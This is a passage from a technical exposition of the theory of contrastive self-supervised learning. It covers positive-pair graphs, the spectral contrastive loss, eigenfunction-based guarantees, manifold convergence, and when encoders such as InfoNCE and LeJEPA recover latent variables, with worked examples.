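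This counterexample works only if each view belongs to a single photograph. If cropping can turn two photographs of cars into the same picture of a tyre, the encoder must give that picture one embedding, and perfect alignment then puts every view of both photographs at that point. Shared views can therefore pull a class together even though the loss uses no labels.

### From shared views to a bound on classification

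Zhang and colleagues describe this with a graph in which each photograph is a node and an edge joins two photographs that share a view. They assume that each class forms a connected graph, so a chain of shared views links any two of its photographs. If partners are never more than $\delta$ apart in the embedding, each link adds only a small distance, and the spread of a class is at most about $D\delta$, where $D$ is the radius of its graph, counted in links.

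Their theorem compares the contrastive loss with the loss of a classifier that uses the average embedding of each class as its weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(f)\;\le\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}(f)+2D\delta+4\sqrt{\alpha}+\frac{e}{\sqrt M}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability that two partners have different labels, $M$ is the number of negatives and $e\approx2.718$. Both losses average over the alternatives instead of summing, so they stay comparable when the number of negatives differs from the number of classes. A lower bound of the same kind also holds. The two losses are equal if partners coincide and always share a label, and the number of negatives is unlimited.

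With the 16,382 negatives that Chen and colleagues used, the last term is only 0.02. The label term is much larger, at 0.4 even if only 1% of partners differ in label. For two classes, the classification loss ranges from 0 for guessing to about −0.57 at best, so 0.4 is most of the range. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying the conditions that matter than for predicting accuracy.

One of these conditions is that the distortions are strong enough for photographs to share views, unlike in the counterexample, but not so strong that photographs of different classes share them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by varying how much of an image each crop kept. Probe accuracy was 25% when crops kept at least 99% of the image, 75% when they kept anywhere from 8% to 100%, and 29% when they kept 1% to 3%.

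They also drew the graphs by making 20 views of each image and joining two images if any of their views were close enough in a pretrained embedding. With the middle setting, 96.4% of the edges joined images of the same class, while with the smallest crops 87.6% joined images of different classes. This supports the trade-off, but because the edges mark similar views rather than identical ones, the experiment does not show whether real crops overlap as the theorem requires, and there is evidence that they may not.

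### The positive-pair graph

A graph that records only whether two photographs share a view leaves out how often they do. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) had already used a weighted graph whose nodes are views instead of photographs. In this positive-pair graph, which the paper calls the augmentation graph, the edge between views $x$ and $x'$ has weight $p(x,x')$, the probability of drawing them as a positive pair. The graph includes every view of every photograph that could occur, including photographs outside the training set.

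The weights at a node add up to $p(x)$, the probability of drawing that view. Dividing each weight by the square roots of the totals at its two ends gives the normalised adjacency matrix,

$$\bar A_{xx'}=\frac{p(x,x')}{\sqrt{p(x)\,p(x')}}=\sqrt{p(x)\,p(x')}\;r(x,x'),$$

where $r$ is the density ratio. The division prevents common views from dominating the matrix.

We can find the graph's clusters from the eigenvectors of $\bar A$. An eigenvector assigns a number to every view, and multiplying it by $\bar A$ scales all these numbers by the same factor, the eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue is always 1, and it occurs $m$ times if the graph consists of $m$ separate pieces. We can then choose its eigenvectors so that each is zero outside one piece. If a few weak edges join the pieces, some of these eigenvalues drop slightly below 1, and the eigenvectors are still approximately combinations of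 the ones for the separate pieces.

Spectral clustering, a classical method for dividing a graph into groups, uses this property. It places the top $k$ eigenvectors side by side as columns and takes row $x$ as the coordinates of node $x$. For photographs, the matrix is too large to write down because it has a row for every possible view. HaoChen and colleagues showed that a network can learn equivalent coordinates from sampled pairs.

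### A contrastive loss that factorises the matrix

They train the encoder on the spectral contrastive loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(f)=-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^\top f(x'))^2\big],$$

where $x'$ is an independent view. The first term pulls partners together, as in InfoNCE, and the second pushes the inner products of independent views towards zero.

To see what minimises this loss, consider approximating $\bar A$ by $FF^\top$, where $F$ is a matrix with one row $u_x$ of length $k$ for each view. Write each row as $u_x=\sqrt{p(x)}\,f(x)$. The squared error of the approximation is

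$$\sum_{x,x'}\left(\frac{p(x,x')}{\sqrt{p(x)p(x')}}-u_x^\top u_{x'}\right)^2=\text{const}-2\sum_{x,x'}p(x,x')\,f(x)^\top f(x')+\sum_{x,x'}p(x)p(x')\big(f(x)^\top f(x')\big)^2.$$

The constant contains the squared entries of $\bar A$, which do not depend on the encoder. The middle sum is an average over positive pairs and the last is an average over independent pairs, so together they are the spectral contrastive loss. Minimising the loss therefore means finding the best approximation of rank at most $k$ to $\bar A$.

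The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem gives the solution to this problem. The best approximation keeps the $k$ largest eigenvalues $\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_k$ and drops the rest. If $v_i$ is the $i$th eigenvector, scaled to length 1, then up to a rotation the optimal embedding is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(x)}}\big(\sqrt{\gamma_1}\,v_1(x),\dots,\sqrt{\gamma_k}\,v_k(x)\big).$$

A linear probe can undo the rotation and scaling of the coordinates. The factor $1/\sqrt{p(x)}$ is positive and the same for every class, so it does not change which class gets the highest score.

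Inner products here approximate the density ratio, whereas in InfoNCE they approximate its logarithm. Pairs that never occur are therefore easier to represent, because their inner product should be 0, which perpendicular vectors provide, instead of minus infinity.

The factorisation $FF^\top$ needs a symmetric matrix, but pairs of states ordered in time may not give one. If the two members of a pair have separate encoders, the same calculation gives singular vectors instead of eigenvectors. Eigenvectors of a related matrix, the successor matrix, also appear in work on value functions.

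### The four views in two dimensions

In the example with two dog views and two cat views, every view has probability 0.25, so $\bar A$ is the table of joint probabilities divided by 0.25. Its entries are 0.48 for a view with itself, 0.36 for the two different views of one animal and 0.08 for views of different animals. The table below gives its eigenvectors divided by $\sqrt{p(x)}=0.5$.

| Eigenvalue | Two dog views | Two cat views | Separates |
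|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | nothing |
| 0.68 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | dogs from cats |
| 0.12 | 1.41, −1.41 | 0, 0 | one dog view from the other |
| 0.12 | 0, 0 | 1.41, −1.41 | one cat view from the other |

The optimal two-dimensional encoder keeps the first two rows and multiplies each by the square root of its eigenvalue. Since $\sqrt{0.68}=0.825$, both dog views lie at $(1,0.825)$ and both cat views at $(1,-0.825)$. The inner product is $1+0.68=1.68$ for two views of the same animal and $1-0.68=0.32$ for views of different animals.

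The value across animals matches the true density ratio exactly, while 1.68 is the average of the two density ratios within an animal, 1.92 and 1.44. The encoder gives all views of the same animal the same representation, and a linear probe can separate dogs from cats without error. The clusters collapse to points because the encoder has too few dimensions for the smaller eigenvalues. With four dimensions, it would reproduce all the density ratios, keep the views of each animal apart, and reach a lower minimum loss, so alignment alone would not cause the collapse.

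### What the linear-probe bound requires

HaoChen and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the best linear probe. If the embedding has at least twice as many dimensions as there are classes, and the network can represent a minimiser of the loss, then

$$\text{error}\;\le\;\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\rho_{\lfloor k/2\rfloor}^{2}}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms of $k$. In this bound $\alpha$ is the error of the best classifier that sees a single view and predicts the class of the photograph behind it. It is small when photographs of different classes rarely share a view.

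The quantity $\rho_j$ measures how hard it is to cut the graph into $j$ groups. In any division, each group has some share of its weight on edges that leave the group, and the division is scored by the largest of these shares. The lowest score among all divisions into $j$ groups is $\rho_j$. In the four-view example, separating dogs from cats gives $\rho_2=0.16$, but $\rho_3=0.52$ because a third group would have to split the views of one animal. The jump from $\rho_2$ to $\rho_3$ means that the graph has two clusters.

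The bound is small when the connections inside the clusters are strong compared with those between classes. A class can consist of several clusters, such as one for each breed in the class "dog", as long as $k$ is large enough to give each cluster its own directions.

The main step of the proof is short when there are two classes and $N$ equally likely views. Let the vector $g$ hold the label, 0 or 1, that the best classifier assigns to each view, and let $g_\perp$ be the part of $g$ that the top $k$ eigenvectors cannot express. Every eigenvector in that part has an eigenvalue of at most $\gamma_{k+1}$, so

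$$(1-\gamma_{k+1})\,\|g_\perp\|^2\;\le\;g^\top(I-\bar A)\,g=\frac N2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g(x)-g(x^+))^2\big]\;\le\;N\alpha.$$

The expectation in the middle is the probability that two partners get different labels. Dividing by $N(1-\gamma_{k+1})$ shows that some linear function of the embedding predicts the labels with a mean squared error of at most $\alpha/(1-\gamma_{k+1})$. The higher-order Cheeger inequality, a result from graph theory, then lets us replace $1-\gamma_{k+1}$ with $\rho^2$, up to a logarithmic factor.

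Clusters in this sense do not have to be compact. In one of the paper's examples, each class is a stretched and bent Gaussian cloud, and the centres of two classes can be much closer together than two typical points of one class. Grouping points by distance fails on such data, but the bound still guarantees a small error, because small steps connect each cloud end to end.

All these quantities describe the graph of possible views. The graph of an actual training set would have almost no edges, since two photographs in it almost never share a view. HaoChen and colleagues therefore bound the difference between the training loss and the population loss, using a measure of the complexity of the network family. The number of photographs their result requires grows polynomially with that complexity and with the number of dimensions. If the network could assign an arbitrary vector to every view,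 nothing it learned from the training photographs would carry over to new ones. The guarantee thus depends on the architecture, even though the architecture does not appear in the formula for the optimal embedding.

### The best coordinates for functions that change little between views

A user may want to predict something other than a class label. Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Can Find an Optimal Basis for Approximately View-Invariant Functions*, look for the best representation when all we know about the target function $g$ is that it changes little between partners:

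$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g(x)-g(x^+))^2\big]\le\epsilon.$$

If the distortions do not depend on the label, the left side is at most twice the mean squared error of $g$ as a predictor of the label. The assumption therefore holds with a small $\epsilon$ for any target that can be predicted accurately from a single view.

The analysis uses a random walk on the graph, which moves from a view to a random partner, then to a partner of that partner, and so on. An eigenfunction $h_i$ of the walk is a function whose average over the partners of $x$ is $\gamma_i h_i(x)$. The eigenvalues are those of $\bar A$, and the eigenfunctions are its eigenvectors divided by $\sqrt{p(x)}$, as in the table above. Any target is a combination $g=\sum_i c_i h_i$, and its average squared change between partners is

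$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g(x)-g(x^+))^2\big]=2\sum_i(1-\gamma_i)\,c_i^2.$$

Eigenfunctions with eigenvalues near 1 hardly change between the two members of a positive pair, so a target that also hardly changes can have large coefficients on them but only small coefficients on the others.

Suppose we can keep only $k$ functions and must predict $g$ by a linear combination of them. If we keep the top $k$ eigenfunctions, the smallest mean squared error is the sum of $c_i^2$ over the remaining eigenfunctions. The average squared change is at least $2(1-\gamma_{k+1})$ times this sum and at most $\epsilon$, so the error is at most $\epsilon/(2(1-\gamma_{k+1}))$.

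No other choice of $k$ functions has a smaller worst-case error, so the top $k$ eigenfunctions are minimax optimal. The top $k+1$ eigenfunctions span a space of $k+1$ dimensions, so for any $k$ functions we might keep, some combination of these eigenfunctions is orthogonal to all of them. The functions we kept are useless for predicting this combination, so the error is its full mean square. Its average squared change is at most $2(1-\gamma_{k+1})$ times its mean square, so we can scale it to a mean square of $\epsilon/(2(1-\gamma_{k+1}))$ without violating the assumption.

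In the four-view example, let the target be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The target differs between partners in 16% of pairs, so its average squared change is $0.16\times4=0.64$. With $\epsilon=0.64$ and the top two eigenfunctions, the worst error over all allowed targets is $0.64/1.76$, or about 0.36. If we instead keep the constant and the function that separates the two dog views, the worst error is 1, because these functions cannot predict the difference between dogs and cats at all.

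Keeping more eigenfunctions lowers this error but makes the probe harder to fit. Johnson and colleagues bound the error from having only $n$ labelled views by a term proportional to $k/\sqrt n$. Their optimality result covers only the worst case under a single assumption, so someone who knows more about the target could choose better functions. The result also assumes that the later task draws its views from the same distribution as training.

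The result is about the eigenfunctions, but InfoNCE learns different coordinates, so an InfoNCE encoder needs an extra step after training before the guarantee applies to it. Johnson and colleagues take the trained critic's estimate of the density ratio, $e^{f(x)^\top f(x')/\tau}$, and apply kernel principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance from a table of similarities. They prove that with the exact density ratio, kernel PCA gives the functions $\sqrt{\gamma_i}\,h_i$. The spectral contrastive loss learns these same coordinates up to a rotation.

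They tested the method on two artificial tasks for which they could calculate the density ratio. In the first, overlapping rectangles on a grid took the place of photographs, and a view was a random grid point inside a rectangle. The second used a small set of handwritten MNIST digits, and each view consisted of 10, 20 or 50 pixels sampled at random from a rotated or shifted digit.

Several losses and critics recovered the eigenfunctions well after tuning. Common restrictions made the match worse, such as a smaller output layer, embeddings of fixed length with a linear critic, or a critic without an adjustable constant. On the digits, the method also recovered fewer eigenfunctions when the distortions were weaker. This was partly due to kernel PCA, since the same trend appeared when it used the exact density ratio. Weak distortions push many eigenvalues close to 1, where they are hard to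 tell apart. Ordinary image distortions may do the same, so success on these two tasks is limited evidence that the method would work on photographs.

Methods without negatives can solve the same spectral problem. If we minimise the average squared distance between partners while requiring the coordinates to have mean square 1 and be orthogonal to each other, then by the formula above the best coordinates are again the top eigenfunctions. VICReg's two penalties are a looser form of these requirements, and Johnson and colleagues found that a method for computing eigenfunctions, adapted to positive pairs, closely resembles VICReg. Balestriero and LeCun had already connected contrastive and non-contrastive methods to a wider family of spectral embeddings in 2022.

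### From the graph to the data manifold

When classes are nearly disconnected, the top eigenvectors are nearly constant on each class. But two classes can also lie on one connected manifold. Li and Neuman (2026), in *Consistency of Augmentation Graph and Network Approximability in Contrastive Learning*, give the example of huskies and Alaskan malamutes, which look so alike that there may be no gap between them. To describe the embedding in such cases, they study the eigenvectors within a single piece of the graph.

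Their main tool is the graph Laplacian. Applied to a function $f$ on the views, it computes

$$(Lf)(x)\;\propto\;\sum_{x'}w(x,x')\,\big(f(x)-f(x')\big),$$

where $w$ is the weight of an edge. The result is zero where $f(x)$ equals the weighted average of its neighbours. Li and Neuman prove, under conditions described below, that as the sample grows the graph Laplacian approaches a constant multiple of

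$$\Delta f=-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{div}\big(q^2\,\nabla f\big).$$

This is a weighted Laplace–Beltrami operator, which extends the second derivative to curved surfaces. Here $\nabla f$ is the slope of $f$ along the manifold, $q$ is the density of the views after projection onto the manifold, and div is the divergence, which measures the net outflow from a point. On a line with constant density, the operator gives $-f''$ times a constant.

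The eigenfunctions with the smallest eigenvalues are the best embedding coordinates here, because a small eigenvalue of the Laplacian corresponds to a large eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix. They minimise $\int|\nabla f|^2q^2$ for a given mean square. Steep slopes add little to this integral where data are sparse, so the functions stay nearly flat in dense regions and change across the gaps. In the extreme case of well-separated clusters, almost all of the change occurs where there are almost no data.

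If the data have no gaps, the same eigenfunctions describe the shape of the manifold. Suppose a ball moves on a circular track and every position is equally likely. The lowest eigenfunctions after the constant are the cosine and sine of the ball's angle, so using these two as coordinates reproduces the circle.

With too few dimensions, though, the embedding can miss part of the shape. Suppose the ball's hue also varies in a loop, and the track is ten times as long as the hue loop, measured along the manifold. The first 18 eigenfunctions after the constant are then waves with one to nine periods around the track, and none of them depends on hue. An embedding built from these 18 maps all balls at the same position to the same point, whatever their hue. It represents position in detail but doesn't preserve neighbourhoods, which is the second of the four meanings of "reflects the geometry".

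### The conditions for convergence

The theorem assumes that the photographs are drawn independently from a smooth, connected manifold of finite size without a boundary, with a density that is smooth and nowhere zero. Photographs of a ball on a table don't meet these conditions, because the table's edges give the manifold a boundary. The theorem also assumes that each view is a photograph plus Gaussian noise, and that each photograph produces a limited number of views. Li and Neuman argue that the noise also stands for small shifts and rotations, but a crop that keeps a tenth of a photograph is not a small change.

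They also modify the graph. An edge joins two views only if they are within a distance $\varepsilon$, and its weight depends on a smaller scale $\varepsilon_w=\varepsilon^\tau$ with $\tau>2$. The noise is smaller still, proportional to $\varepsilon^{\tau+1}$. The distance $\varepsilon$ must shrink as the number of views $n$ grows, but no faster than $(\log n/n)^{1/(m+4)}$ up to a constant, where $m$ is the dimension of the manifold. The error in the eigenvectors is then proportional to $\varepsilon$, so how fast it can shrink as $n$ grows depends on $m$ and not on the number of pixels.

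The effective neighbourhood has a radius of about $\varepsilon_w$, but the theorem scales the sum as if the radius were $\varepsilon$. Multiplying out the Gaussians in the definition of the weight gives a factor $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/4\varepsilon_w^2}$, which is negligible beyond a few multiples of $\varepsilon_w$. Since $\varepsilon_w$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon$, most of the permitted edges have almost no weight. On a manifold of four or more dimensions, with the smallest permitted $\varepsilon$, the expected number of views of other photographs within $\varepsilon_w$ of a given view falls to zero as $n$ grows. A limit of the same form is plausible with more data and a different scaling factor, but the published rate looks too optimistic.

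The result also helps justify HaoChen and colleagues' assumption that a network can represent the best embedding. Eigenfunctions of the limiting operator are smooth, and smooth functions are easy for networks to approximate. Li and Neuman use this to prove that a suitable network exists, whose width depends mainly on the manifold's dimension, but they do not show that training finds it.

In a simulation, they sampled 4,000 points from a two-dimensional dumbbell, two wide regions joined by a narrow neck. With the recommended scales, the first eigenvectors after the constant one separated the two ends at the neck. When the noise, the weights and the edges all had the same scale, which they identify with HaoChen and colleagues' setting, the eigenvectors did not separate the ends there.

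On photographs, the recommended noise made little difference to accuracy. After 800 passes through CIFAR-10, the modified spectral method had a probe accuracy of 91.7%, compared with 92.1% for the original. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the modified method had 58.6% after 200 passes, compared with 62.5% for the original, but the two were level after 800. The modified method needs less tuning of the noise, but these scores do not test whether the embeddings follow a manifold.

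## Recovering the variables that generated the data

The eigenfunctions in the last section give coordinates on the data manifold, but these need not be the latent variables. In the example of the ball on a long track, 18 coordinates described its position and none described its hue. The strongest of the four claims about geometry is that the encoder recovers the latent variables up to a rotation. Theorists call this kind of guarantee identifiability, meaning that every encoder that minimises the loss must match the latent variables, apart from a stated ambiguity. In linear identifiability, the ambiguity is at most an unknown linear map, often a rotation.

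### Why unpaired data are not enough

Independent component analysis (ICA), which predates contrastive learning, tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from the recordings of several microphones. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that if the mixing is nonlinear, the mixtures alone do not determine the sources.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* gives an example. Let $z=(z_1,z_2)$ be two independent standard Gaussian variables, and suppose we observe each point after rotating it about the origin through an angle of $\pi$ times its distance from the origin. This turns a straight line through the origin into a spiral. The point $(0.5,0)$ makes a quarter turn and lands at $(0,0.5)$, $(1,0)$ makes a half turn and lands at $(-1,0)$, and $(2,0)$ makes a full turn and returns to where it started.

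The observations $x$ have the same distribution as $z$, because the density of a standard Gaussian depends only on the distance from the origin and the map only rotates each circle in place. But the map scrambles the coordinates, so a linear regression of $z$ on $x$ explains only about 1% of the variance of $z$. Someone who sees only the points $x$ cannot tell whether they are the latent variables or a scrambled version of them. A penalty that makes embeddings Gaussian, like the one in LeJEPA, does not help by itself, because the scrambled points already satisfy it.

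The missing information can come from pairing each observation with a partner that has a similar $z$. The points $(1,0)$ and $(1.1,0)$ are 0.1 apart, but the map rotates the second 18 degrees more than the first, so their images are 0.34 apart. Averaged over the whole cloud, the squared distance between very close partners is about 11 times as large in $x$ as in $z$. Undoing the spiral therefore brings partners closer together without changing the distribution.

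In 2016, Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka used relations between observations in this way when they applied a contrastive method to time series whose statistics change over time. In 2017, they extended the approach to stationary series in which successive values depend on each other.

### Latent variables on a sphere

Zimmermann and colleagues proved that InfoNCE also recovers latent variables. Their theorem has four main premises:

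- The latent vector $z$ lies on the unit sphere in $N$ dimensions, and every point of the sphere is equally likely.
- The partner's latent vector $\tilde z$ has a density proportional to $e^{\kappa z^\top\tilde z}$. This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere centred on the anchor. A larger $\kappa$ keeps partners closer.
- The unknown map $g$ that produces observations never sends two latent vectors to the same observation.
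- The encoder outputs points on a sphere of the same dimension and is flexible enough to reach the optimum, and the number of negatives is unlimited.

The theorem does not require knowing $g$, because the density ratio stays the same when we change variables from $z$ to $x=g(z)$. The change multiplies the joint density of a pair and the product of its marginal densities by the same factors. Under these premises, the ratio is a constant times $e^{\kappa z^\top\tilde z}$, so the optimal critic is $\kappa z^\top\tilde z$ plus a constant. Embeddings can match this inner product of the latent vectors.

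To turn this into a proof, write $h(z)=f(g(z))$ for the map from latent variables to embeddings. As the number of negatives $M$ grows, the loss approaches a cross-entropy,

$$\mathcal L-\log M+\log|\mathcal Z|\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb E\big[-\log q_h(\tilde z\mid z)\big],\qquad q_h(\tilde z\mid z)=\frac{e^{h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)/\tau}}{C_h(z)},$$

where $|\mathcal Z|$ is the area of the sphere, $\tau$ is the temperature and $C_h(z)$ makes the density $q_h$ integrate to 1. This step needs the uniform distribution. Because the negatives cover the sphere evenly, their average in the loss becomes the integral $C_h(z)$ divided by the area.

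A cross-entropy is smallest when the two distributions agree, so the best encoder satisfies $q_h(\tilde z\mid z)=p(\tilde z\mid z)$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\frac{h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)}{\tau}-\log C_h(z)=\kappa\,z^\top\tilde z-\log C_p,$$

where $C_p$ is the corresponding constant for the true distribution. Suppose the embeddings have length $\sqrt{\tau\kappa}$, which a network can arrange by learning a scale for its output. If we set $\tilde z=z$, the first term on each side equals $\kappa$, so $C_h(z)=C_p$. What remains is

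$$h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)=\tau\kappa\,z^\top\tilde z\quad\text{for every pair.}$$

The encoder therefore preserves inner products up to a constant. This means that the embeddings of the $N$ unit vectors $e_1,\dots,e_N$ along the axes are also perpendicular and of equal length, so they form a new set of axes. The $i$th coordinate of $z$ is $z^\top e_i$, so $h(z)$ has the same coordinate along the new $i$th axis, apart from the common scale. So $h$ is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, times a constant.

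Zimmermann and colleagues assumed that $h$ is differentiable. Zaliaduonis and colleagues removed that assumption with a proof that needs distances to be preserved only for almost all pairs. They also point out that the von Mises–Fisher premise fails when distortions leave some latent variables unchanged, because it allows any point on the sphere to be paired with any other.

### How much the spherical premises matter in experiments

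To test the theorem, Zimmermann and colleagues sampled ten latent variables and passed them through a random invertible network with three hidden layers. They measured recovery with $R^2$, the share of the latent variables' variance that a linear regression on the embedding explains. Contrastive training reached 99.4%, compared with 99.7% for a network trained directly on the latent variables and 67% for the raw observations.

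Violating the premises hardly lowered these scores. With Gaussian or Laplace noise between partners on the sphere, $R^2$ was 99.9%, and it stayed above 98% when the latent variables were unbounded and far from uniform. It dropped sharply only when the overall distribution of the latent variables was narrower than the distribution of partners around an anchor. In that case a negative is typically as close to the anchor as the true partner, so the task gives no useful signal.

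They also proved a version of the theorem for latent variables that fill a convex region such as a box, if the critic uses the same distance as the distribution of partners. If that distance is not Euclidean, the encoder can recover each variable separately, up to order, sign and scale. For example, the sum of absolute differences changes when we rotate the axes, so it depends on their orientation. When pairs in a box were drawn using this distance, the average correlation between each latent variable and its matching output was 98.6%. With Gaussian pairs and an unbounded output space it was 58%, because a Gaussian looks the same after any rotation.

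### LeJEPA in a Gaussian world

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, from May 2026, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved a similar result for LeJEPA, which has no negatives. They make three assumptions about how a latent vector $z$ and its partner $z'$ arise:

- Independence: the latent variables are independent, and each one changes independently of the others.
- Stationarity: $z$ and $z'$ have the same distribution.
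- Additive noise: $z_i'=m_i(z_i)+\eta_i$, where $m_i$ is some function and the noise $\eta_i$ does not depend on $z_i$.

Their main theorem further assumes that $z$ is standard Gaussian and that $m_i$ is multiplication by a constant $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Stationarity then fixes the noise:

$$z_i'=\rho z_i+\eta_i,\quad\text{where }\eta_i\text{ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance }1-\rho^2.$$

Each latent variable has correlation $\rho$ with its value in the partner. This is a discrete version of the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which a variable moves randomly but drifts back towards its mean.

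The name of LeJEPA's Gaussian penalty is Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization (SIGReg). The theorem treats it as fully successful, so training only has to bring partners together under a Gaussian constraint:

$$\min_h\;\mathbb E\big[\|h(z')-h(z)\|^2\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(z)\sim\mathcal N(0,I_N).$$

Every coordinate of $h(z)$ has variance 1, so the mean squared distance between partners in each coordinate is $2-2\,\mathbb E[h_i(z')h_i(z)]$. Minimising this distance is the same as maximising the correlation between partners.

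### Why nonlinear features have lower correlation

The proof finds the features with the highest correlation by expanding each coordinate of $h$ in Hermite polynomials. For one variable, the first few are $z$, $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$. They are uncorrelated when $z$ is Gaussian, so any function's variance is the sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on.

Averaging over the noise multiplies the polynomial of degree $d$ by $\rho^d$. For degree 2 we can check this directly:

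$$\mathbb E\big[z'^2-1\mid z\big]=\rho^2z^2+(1-\rho^2)-1=\rho^2(z^2-1).$$

Different Hermite polynomials also remain uncorrelated across the two members of a pair. If a coordinate has a share $w_d$ of its variance at degree $d$, its correlation between partners is therefore

$$w_1\rho+w_2\rho^2+w_3\rho^3+\cdots\;\le\;\rho,$$

and the two sides are equal only if all the variance is linear.

Suppose $\rho=0.9$. A linear feature has a correlation of 0.9 between partners, and a purely quadratic one has $0.9^2=0.81$. A feature that is half linear and half quadratic, such as $\big(z+(z^2-1)/\sqrt2\big)/\sqrt2$, has a correlation of $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.81=0.855$. Its mean squared distance between partners is 0.29, compared with 0.20 for the linear feature.

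It follows that the loss is at least $2(1-\rho)N$, and that an encoder reaches this value only if $h(z)=Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation with or without a reflection (Theorem 1 of the paper). At this value, the bound on the correlations makes every coordinate of $h$ linear, and the requirement that the outputs be uncorrelated with variance 1 restricts the linear map to the form of $Q$. The theorem covers any encoder for which the averages exist. An encoder that reaches the minimum also reproduces how the latent variables change between partners. Klindt and colleagues checked this proof and the others in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, though they entered some standard results as axioms.

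For this way of making pairs, the eigenfunctions from the previous section are Hermite polynomials, and those of degree $d$ have eigenvalue $\rho^d$. The eigenvalue $\rho$ occurs $N$ times, once for each latent variable, so an encoder with $N$ outputs keeps exactly the linear functions of those variables. The proof uses only the covariance of the embeddings, not their full distribution, so the theorem would also hold for a penalty like VICReg's that only controls covariances.

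The argument depends on all latent variables changing at the same rate. If one has $\rho=0.99$ and another has $\rho=0.9$, the quadratic function of the slower variable has a correlation of $0.99^2\approx0.98$, which is still above 0.9. An encoder with two uncorrelated outputs can then do best by representing the slow variable twice, once linearly and once squared, and dropping the fast one. Klindt and colleagues observed this in an experiment with unequal rates. The representation of the ball on the long track omitted its hue for the same reason.

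The number of outputs also has to match the number of latent variables. With eight latent variables and four outputs, the encoder recovered 49% of the latent variables' total variance. With 12 or 16 outputs, it recovered 99%. Someone who doesn't know how many latent variables there are can estimate the number by adding outputs until the encoder stops using all of them equally.

### Which distributions allow linear recovery

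Theorem 2 of *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* is a converse. If every encoder that minimises the loss with uncorrelated outputs of variance 1 is linear, the latent variables must be Gaussian. The proof considers a latent variable that changes in very small steps with a constant amount of noise $K$. If its density is $p$, the features with the highest correlations over time satisfy

$$\frac{1}{p}\,\frac{d}{dz}\Big[K\,p\,\varphi'(z)\Big]=-\lambda\,\varphi(z).$$

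For linear recovery, $\varphi(z)=z$ must be a solution (taking the mean to be zero). Its slope is 1, so the equation becomes $K(\log p)'(z)=-\lambda z$. Integrating gives $\log p(z)=\text{const}-\lambda z^2/(2K)$, so $p$ is Gaussian.

The theorem rules out exact linear recovery for other distributions, but approximate recovery can still be good. For a variable $z$ that is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and reflects at the ends, the best feature is $\sin(\pi z/2)$. (The theorem covers variables that can take any real value, but the equation is the same.) This curve flattens near the ends, yet a linear function of it still explains 98.6% of the variance of $z$. In general, the best feature either always increases or always decreases with $z$, so it keeps the order of the values even when it distorts their spacing.

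Gaussian latent variables are not sufficient either, because the way they change matters. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a map that flips the sign of $z$ when it lies between −1 and 1 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The map keeps the distribution Gaussian, but if partners arise by applying it and then the usual noise, the Hermite polynomials are no longer the eigenfunctions. They argue that a process that changes continuously with constant noise cannot make such jumps over short intervals.

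The result also depends on the loss. In Zimmermann and colleagues' theorem for a box, the latent variables are independent and uniform, not Gaussian, but the encoder still recovers them linearly because the critic matches the distribution of partners. Klindt and colleagues consider smooth, invertible encoders in the limit of very close partners. They prove that if the embeddings must have the same distribution as the latent variables, whatever that distribution is, the best encoder preserves all distances. So non-Gaussian latent variables would be no obstacle if the penalty used their distribution as its target, but in practice nobody knows that distribution.

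In experiments with other distributions, encoders were trained on two latent variables with densities ranging from heavy-tailed, through Laplace and Gaussian, to nearly uniform. For SIGReg, VICReg and InfoNCE, linear recovery was best when the latent variables were Gaussian. VICReg failed when the tails were heavier than a Gaussian's, while SIGReg and InfoNCE recovered the latent variables well over a wider range of distributions. Controlling only the covariance, as VICReg does, is therefore enough under the Gaussian theorem's assumptions but less robust when they don't hold.

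### When training only comes close to the optimum

A trained encoder never reaches the exact minimum. Theorem 3 of the paper bounds the resulting error. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds the best value for outputs with the same total variance, and let $\varepsilon$ measure how far the covariance matrix of the outputs is from the identity. If the outputs have mean zero, there is a rotation $Q$ such that

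$$\mathbb E\big[\|h(z)-Qz\|^2\big]\le D+(\varepsilon+D)^2,\qquad D=\frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

The quantity $D$ limits how much of the variance can be nonlinear. Moving one unit of variance from degree 1 to degree 2 lowers the correlation by $\rho-\rho^2$ and raises the loss by twice that amount, and moving it to a higher degree raises the loss more. The squared term accounts for the remaining linear part, which may not be a rotation.

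For the half-quadratic feature at $\rho=0.9$, the excess loss is $0.29-0.20=0.09$, so $D=0.09/0.18=0.5$, which is exactly the quadratic share of the feature's variance. The feature has variance 1, so $\varepsilon=0$ and the bound is $0.5+0.25=0.75$, while the true error is about 0.59.

The squared term makes the bound weak in high dimensions. Suppose that $\rho=0.9$, the covariance is perfect and the loss is 1% above its minimum. The bound on the error is then 1.1% of the total latent variance with one latent variable, but 26% with 2,048.

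### Recovery in up to 4,096 dimensions

Recovery in high dimensions was much better than this bound guarantees. Klindt and colleagues mixed 2 to 4,096 Gaussian latent variables with a random invertible network and trained an encoder on pairs with $\rho=0.95$. The encoder had the architecture of the inverse network, so it could represent a solution. The table gives $R^2$ for recovering the latent variables linearly.

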